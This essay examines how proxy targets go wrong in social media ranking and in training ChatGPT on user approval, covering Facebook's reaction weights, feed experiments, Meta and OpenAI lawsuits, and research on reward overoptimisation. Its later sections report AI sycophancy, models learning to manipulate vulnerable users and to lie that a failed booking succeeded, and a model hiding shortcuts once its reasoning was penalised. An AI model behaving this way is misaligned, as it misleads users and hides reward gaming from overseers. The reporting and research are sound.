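According to Nieman Lab (2021), when Facebook decided to count each emoji reaction as five likes, one employee asked whether the feed would end up with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, and a colleague thought it was possible.

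In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality political news and abusive political posts. By then Facebook had cut the weight of all emoji reactions from five points to four. Staff proposed weighting the angry reaction lower than the others, but managers decided against treating emotions differently. In 2020 research also showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and that autumn it set anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two.

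Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity did not change. The company could have improved the feed several years earlier, with little or no loss of activity, by correcting this part of the target error.

Facebook could also halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, but this safeguard was too weak for some posts. Most posts scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few scored as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

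Reshares were harder to fix because of how Facebook judged its own changes. The ranking gave extra points to posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this bonus for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. Under an internal proposal, Facebook would remove the bonus from all posts in certain countries at high risk of violence or unrest, because the software that identified political posts missed many of them there.

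But when a team proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was reluctant. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, recorded him as saying, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. The team therefore couldn't launch a fix that significantly lowered the metric, even if the lost interactions were the ones it was meant to remove.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman said the 2018 metric was not a major change because the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. She added that it had tested several versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

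Stone's point about timing is sound, but most of the staff had made a weaker claim than the one he was answering. They warned that the metric rewarded sensational posts, which can be true even if the metric never changed anyone's politics. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

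Facebook also had evidence for ranking in general. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that people preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones and used Facebook less as soon as the ranking was turned off. The employee also thought that ranking discouraged personal posts and helped bad content spread. How much people use Facebook is also an awkward test of ranking, because the ranking is designed to increase use.

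### Engagement against what users say they want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's ratings.

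| Users' ratings | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where the ranking picked angrier tweets that users valued less than the ones they would have seen without it. In Twitter's internal tests, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the site, so a test based on use would have counted it as an improvement.

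The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The new feed had less anger and hostility, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. What people say they want is also a proxy, and ranking by it could leave them with feeds that mostly agree with them. With so few tweets to choose from, the experiment could not show whether a platform would find civil posts from the other side that users liked. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

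In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for the action responsible. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and asked them about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and dominance. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, but among the posts available, the ranking was more likely to promote ones that clashed with those values.

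Replies seem to explain much of this. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the ranking appeared to learn more from replies than from more common actions. People mostly liked and reposted things that suited them, and engaged with content they disagreed with mainly by replying, so the claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is too broad.

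The pattern was stronger for Democrats, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Because the study was observational, it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that replies had been the largest cause of posts that provoke anger. Bier said that in July 2026 the company gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, and that such posts fell by about 90%.

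Platforms have a financial reason to keep some toxic content. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them. It used a separate model to classify content as toxic and hid about 7% of what the group would have seen.

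An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people spent 9% less time and saw 27% fewer advertisements. The posts and comments they wrote were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is experimental evidence for part of a feedback loop in which people who see more abuse write more of it, and others then see what they wrote. The researchers did not study the rest of the loop.

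To test whether lower engagement meant that people enjoyed the sites less, the team showed posts to 4,120 people in a separate survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they would have needed more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones. Posts with swearing but no hatred showed no such difference, and people found them more entertaining. A click can therefore reflect enjoyment or something closer to morbid curiosity, and both kinds of click earn the same points.

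### The experiments around the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test whether turning off the ranking on both platforms made people less polarised, as it might if feeds promote angry posts. They measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) summarise the main result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*: replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. In other experiments in the same project, removing reshared posts, showing people less from like-minded sources, or removing political advertisements did not reduce polarisation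 either.

These results deserve as much weight as the leaked memos because the researchers assigned people to feeds at random and measured their attitudes directly, while Facebook's staff mostly studied posts and complaints. The experiment on reshares is especially relevant because staff had singled out reshares as a source of misinformation and outrage. The ranking can promote angry posts, as Milli and colleagues found, without those posts changing how people feel about the other party in general. Someone may feel worse about opponents right after reading an insult but forget it before a survey weeks later.

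The experiments changed the feeds of individual users while publishers and parties went on writing for everybody else's, so they could not show how a change to all feeds would affect what gets posted. If a party had switched to 80% negative posts, as in the calculation above, 80% of its posts in a chronological feed would still have been negative. The experiments also did not test the 2018 ranking, because Facebook had already cut the weight of angry reactions and reduced the bonus for political reshares. Finally, a chronological feed is only one alternative, and it removes the engagement objective without replacing it with a better one.

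None of this shows that feeds do polarise people. It only explains how the experiments might have missed an effect if there was one.

### Switching the ranking on, and changing it

Gauthier and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the ranking's effects last after someone turns it off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had already been using the ranked feed, and others had chosen the chronological one.

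People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 SD. Those who switched the ranking off did not change their views. The researchers suggest this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds afterwards. The Meta experiments, which switched the ranking off, might have missed such an effect.

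But neither switch changed affective polarisation, which agrees with the 2020 results. The opinion shift was also found among the 1,206 people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study, and they may respond differently from most users. The shift is hard to attribute to engagement alone. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect, but the feed also showed news organisations 58% less often and favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. The researchers note that such effects may depend on what a platform's owner wants.

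Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested other objectives directly in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to control the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people in the United States. Some people kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that both sides were likely to find valuable.

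Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, which is roughly how much it grows in two and a half years, on average, in the United States. The effect is small, and it was one of three statistically significant results among ten planned outcomes. But all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and two earlier experiments with changed feeds had found reductions of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

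The effect on use was mixed. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. So an engagement ranking does not always produce the most engagement, and changing it need not reduce use much. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the challenges to stereotypes. The researchers found no improvement in well-being, empathy or knowledge of the news.

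This result is compatible with the null results from 2020. Those experiments removed a ranking, while the 2024 trial replaced it with one designed to reduce hostility and still detected only a small effect. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everybody's feed, because publishers would then have a reason to write different posts, but nobody has tested this. The trial also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

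### The 2026 verdicts

In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta over harm to young people, but the Los Angeles case does not establish that engagement ranking is harmful.

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube, which Google owns, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

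In the US, Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers built their case on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Both features would also work with a chronological feed. They may serve the same commercial aim as engagement ranking, but the jury did not have to decide whether Meta had given comments too much weight, or whether a different ranking would have spared Kaley any harm.

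In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, repeating its view that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had appealed too.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Those findings cover far more than the order of posts in a feed, so they do not isolate the effect of ranking either. Meta said it would appeal.

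In August 2026, after a second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, reported that the judge ruled the company a public nuisance and that the money will go to state programmes. He also ordered safety measures, including warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. These will apply over the next five years, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

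That limit works out at about three hours a day. It restricts how long teenagers can use the feed without changing what the feed is designed to maximise. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and plans to appeal. Many of the measures also depend on Meta knowing its users' ages, and federal privacy law limits the data it can collect from children under 13 to determine them.

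## User approval as a training signal for ChatGPT

Training a chatbot on what users like can change what it tells them, because it writes its own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts, as a social media feed does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Researchers call such flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy.

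OpenAI said it had started to reward GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the model's sycophancy. The company knows its own training better than outsiders do, but it described this explanation as an early assessment and appears to have published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Lawsuits over GPT-4o make much broader claims, mostly about the model's behavior over many months.

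### Several rewards in one score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chat models. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

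Training can move the model towards any wording that raises its score, including wording its developers never considered, because the model doesn't have to match a recorded answer as it would in supervised learning.

OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published the formula that combines them. In the simplest version, reply y to prompt x gets the score

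R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, y)

where rᵢ is one signal and wᵢ is its weight. As with a social media feed, the company has to choose the weights itself.

User ratings are an attractive training signal for a company. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that ratings are free and could allow continuous training, and that satisfied users are good for business. Ratings are also informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can only rate what they know at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can say immediately whether the answer was pleasant, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice.

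### When flattery starts to win

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, so the totals are

Honest: 0.8 + 0.5w

Flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering reply wins when 0.4w is greater than 0.2, which means when w is above 0.5.

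| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | Flattering |

Suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 0.3 to the weight on approval. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher. Together they raise the weight to 0.6, and training starts to favour flattery, although neither team found a problem in its own tests.

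The flattering reply scores higher overall when w exceeds the honest reply's lead in quality divided by the flattering reply's lead in approval, a threshold that differs from prompt to prompt. If the quality signal rates the honest reply only slightly higher, at 0.70 to 0.66, a weight above 0.1 is enough. Software can check a sum or run a program, but it has much less evidence for judging a reply to someone who asks about their marriage. Flattery would therefore probably appear first in personal conversations, where tests of mathematics and coding would not detect it.

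### From release to rollback

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

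Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI admitted that the update had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. There appear to be no public figures on how often ChatGPT gave such responses or how many people came to harm.

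The usual explanation for ChatGPT's flattery, that OpenAI trained it on thumbs-up ratings, is plausible but too simple, because some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also says that changing the system prompt removed much of the problem before the rollback. That improvement is weak evidence against the ratings explanation, though, because new instructions can also suppress a habit that a model learned in training.

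OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, which seems to have made an existing tendency much worse. Training on ratings from paid workers can also encourage sycophancy. A 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, cited in the Georgetown brief, found that models of human preferences often score a well-written sycophantic answer above an accurate one.

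### A test that measured approval again

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version. Users seemed to like the update when the company compared the two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how people used the product.

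The A/B test measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. In the example above, a model that switches from honesty to flattery raises its approval from 0.5 to 0.9. An A/B test would show this as an 80% improvement but would not show that quality had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Training that pushed the model further towards pleasing people and away from helping them would have produced a better test result.

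An A/B test is still useful because it involves real people, so it can show that a model which pleased a simulated user annoys actual ones. However, it cannot show whether pleasing people was the wrong aim. Similarly, testing a model that predicts healthcare costs against patients' bills could not show that sick patients were missing out on care.

Before the release, some experts who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's tests for approving a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than the impressions of a few experts and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

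The A/B test neither increased nor reduced the sycophancy that the badly chosen target had caused. The release then exposed far more people to it, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A feedback loop could also have formed if OpenAI had trained the next version on ratings of the flattering one, but the rollback probably came too soon for that.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. This should help when people come to regret the advice they got, but less when they remain pleased with bad advice. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders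 to verify them.

### What theory says about an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had studied this kind of failure in the abstract several years earlier, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Because the attributes compete for limited resources, the machine can increase the ones in its objective by using up resources that support the others. The paper gives conditions under which pursuing any incomplete objective without limit makes the overall value to the person arbitrarily low.

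A small invented case shows how this happens. Let a be the effort that goes into making a reply pleasant and b the effort that goes into making it candid, with at most 10 units available for both. The true value of the reply is

V = ln a + ln b

Training starts at a = 2 and b = 2 and rewards only a.

| Pleasantness (a) | Candour (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
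| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first, training uses spare effort and the reply improves. Once the spare effort runs out, the reply can become more pleasant only by becoming less candid, and its true value falls without limit. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can be better if the person revises the objective while the machine optimizes it. OpenAI made a crude revision of this kind when it rolled back the update after users complained. The theorem does not predict how much harm a particular update will do, because real training stops well short of the limit and OpenAI's reward included quality as well as approval.

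Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every reply would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

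In one method, the language model wrote n replies and the researchers kept the one that the imitation rated highest. The original's score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and by the time d reaches 10 the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

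In the experiment, larger imitations and those with more training data performed better because they were more accurate copies of the right judge. The same remedy would have been only partial for ChatGPT, because even a perfect prediction of users' thumbs-up ratings would leave the gap between approval and good advice.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when user approval is the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the Llama model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. It learned something harmful in each of the four kinds of conversation they tested.

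In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it gave them advice that left out the drawbacks. When a booking tool failed, it lied that the booking had succeeded or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

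In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only some of the users vulnerable and gave the model background information that hinted at which ones. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of honest advice. A model that is always honest would please 98% of users, one that always encourages would please 2%, and one that tells the two groups apart would please everyone. In an A/B test, the third model would score two percentage points higher than the always-honest one, and a tester who seemed confident and independent would never see its harmful replies.

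The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

This is good evidence that training on user approval can give a model much worse habits than flattery, but it is weaker evidence about ChatGPT. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble, one of which they call unrealistic. The hints about vulnerable users may also have been easier to spot than the signs in a real conversation. OpenAI also added approval to several other signals, some of which worked against sycophancy.

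### A penalty that landed on the reasoning

Developers can also hide a problem by penalising the evidence of it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback could distort such reasoning into justifications for whatever earned the reward.

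In October 2026, Google described an accident of this sort in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but in one training run it also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty had in effect punished the model for admitting shortcuts instead of for taking them. A developer who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have concluded that training had worked, just as OpenAI's A/B test made a flattering model look like an improvement. Google cites the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Unlike the thumbs-up reward, the penalty was an implementation error, so nobody had chosen its target.

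### What flattering replies do to people

Whether approval is a reasonable thing to reward depends on whether flattery does harm. The best evidence on that is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026). They first tested 11 models from several companies, including GPT-4o, on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did.

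Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models' answers favored the poster in 51% of them. The comparable human figure is zero only because the researchers selected the posts this way, so any disagreement with the forum would have counted against the models. Even so, a model that favors the poster in half of such cases is a poor source of second opinions.

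The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic adviser or one that could disagree with them. The table shows how the ratings of people with the sycophantic adviser differed from the others'.

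| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a neutral style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a significant difference. People who considered the adviser objective were affected more.

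In an earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both in an imagined conflict and in the live chat. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these ratings, or on how often people came back, would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

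The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation and did not check later whether people made up with anyone. They also compared the two kinds of advice only with each other, so some of the difference may come from the candid adviser making people doubt themselves rather than from the flattering one making them more sure. That distinction matters less for a company deciding which of two replies to reward.

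The experiments show that companies have an incentive to tolerate sycophancy. They do not show that thumbs-up ratings made the 11 models sycophantic, because the researchers did not train any model on participants' ratings. Cheng and colleagues warn of a loop in which training and engagement metrics both reinforce sycophancy.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent over months of conversations, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI released the sycophantic update two weeks after he died, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

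OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The two accounts could both be partly true, since a chatbot could repeatedly recommend a helpline and still encourage dependence in the rest of a long conversation.

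Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Of the eight suits, including the Raines', five concerned deaths and three concerned people who said that ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that all eight involved GPT-4o and harms that arose "in or after April 2025". That phrase can't refer only to harms after the update, because Raine died before it. The update also lasted only a few days, so it could explain little of what happened over months of use.

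On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 cases from four California counties (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared evidence and legal questions together. Murphy did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective or had harmed anyone.

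*Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes the shared issue in the lawsuits as the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product. The alleged defects include heightened sycophancy, stored memory of intimate details, a humanlike manner, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. A jury could find for the plaintiffs on any of the last four without deciding whether OpenAI had given user approval too much weight.

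Courthouse News reports that in a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit or to pause it while a related state case continues. That ruling was also procedural.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. OpenAI's account of the April update does not support a claim of intent, since it describes a failure to notice the problem. But it does show that the company released a model its users liked despite the doubts of some of its own testers.

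By 1 December 2026, the coordinated proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter legal standards for products. No court appears to have decided in these cases whether ChatGPT is a service or a product, or whether sycophancy caused any of the alleged harm.

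OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers after many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Companies routinely replace old models, so the retirement does not show who is right in the lawsuits.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations over three months and romanticised death. Tech Justice Law (2026) says he had no history of mental illness. He died about two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so his last conversations were probably with a later model.

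## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the seven organisations chose a target that was already in its records or easy to collect. Each then judged its system largely by that target or something close to it, so the tests tended to miss the flaw in the target.

| System | Goal | Target | Source of the gap | What hid it | What enlarged it | Who bore the cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
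| Care programme score | Help the patients with the greatest needs | Next year's medical spending | Black patients got less care for the same illness | Scores matched costs for both groups | Nothing observed | Sicker Black patients who missed a place | A new label closed most of the gap in a test |
| Liver score | More years of life and fewer deaths on the list | Days gained within five years | Later benefits count for nothing | A simulation that probably also stopped at five years | Nothing observed | Younger patients | Reviewers proposed ranking by need |
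| Sepsis alarm | Warn staff early | Sepsis as billed, dated to when staff acted | The label followed doctors' suspicions | Tests counted late alerts as correct | Possibly orders that alerts prompt | Patients it missed, and staff who handled false alarms | Epic replaced the target and the model |
| Child welfare score | Find children in danger | Placement in foster care | Placement depends on the agency's own actions | Families that the agency helped look safe | Possibly the investigations it prompts | Possibly wrongly investigated families and overlooked children | The county dropped repeat reports as a second target |
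| Police forecasts and risk scores | Prevent crime | Reported crime or re-arrest | Records miss more crime in some places | Tests used the same records | Patrols, in simulations | Areas with too many or too few patrols, and defendants with inflated scores | Some police forces stopped using the software |
| Social media feeds | Show people what matters to them | Weighted likes, comments and shares | People comment on things they dislike | Companies judged changes by engagement | Harsher posts from publishers and parties | Users who saw posts they did not want | Facebook cut the weight of emoji reactions |
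| ChatGPT update | Give good answers | A reward that included users' ratings | People can like bad advice | A trial that relied on similar ratings | Training that favoured pleasing replies | Users who got flattery and bad advice | OpenAI withdrew the update |

### Where the error grew

Errors in the care programme's scores and the liver score affected decisions with little correction. The racial gap in the care programme's scores reached enrolment almost unchanged, and doctors could not override the liver ranking. Patients also had little power to change either score, though they can influence some other medical scores. A proposed system for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that this would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect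 their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. The proposal failed partly because of this incentive.

In the other five cases the error grew or may have grown, but the evidence varies in strength.

| Case | Evidence that the error grew | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Observed: publishers and parties described writing harsher posts | A count of posts that rules out other causes |
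| ChatGPT update | Observed: flattery became noticeably worse within days | An experiment that isolates the ratings |
| Police forecasts | Modelled: simulated patrols kept returning to the same places | A study of a real police force |
| Child welfare score | Alleged: the score affects which children the agency can later remove | A test on labels from after the launch |
| Sepsis alarm | Alleged: alerts may prompt the orders that define a case | A comparison with similar hospitals that had no alarm |

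The two cases where feedback loops have been observed are the ones where they can develop fastest. A company can retrain a chatbot in weeks, and a political party can change its posts the next day. The child welfare tool predicts placement over two years, so a loop would take years to appear in the data. The lack of observed loops in the slower cases is therefore only weak evidence that they do not happen.

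An error can do serious harm without growing. The care programme has some of the clearest evidence of who was harmed, yet no later stage is known to have enlarged its error.

### How much people corrected

Organisations often answer criticism of a score by saying that a person makes the final decision. The care programme offers the best test of this defence. Black patients made up a larger share of those the doctors enrolled than they would have if patients had been picked at random at each score. Picking the sickest patients would have raised that share about ten times as much, and the increase under the doctors could be due to chance.

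Doctors could have increased the share of Black patients in the programme to 26.9% without changing how many people they enrolled at each score. Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a programme that ignored the score and enrolled the same number of patients purely by predicted illness, and 29.2% of those patients were Black.

Call screeners in Allegheny County did better at handling scores that a software fault had distorted, but those errors were in individual cases. A target that is wrong for a whole group is harder to notice, because a doctor who sees one Black patient with a middling score does not see the healthier White patients with the same score.

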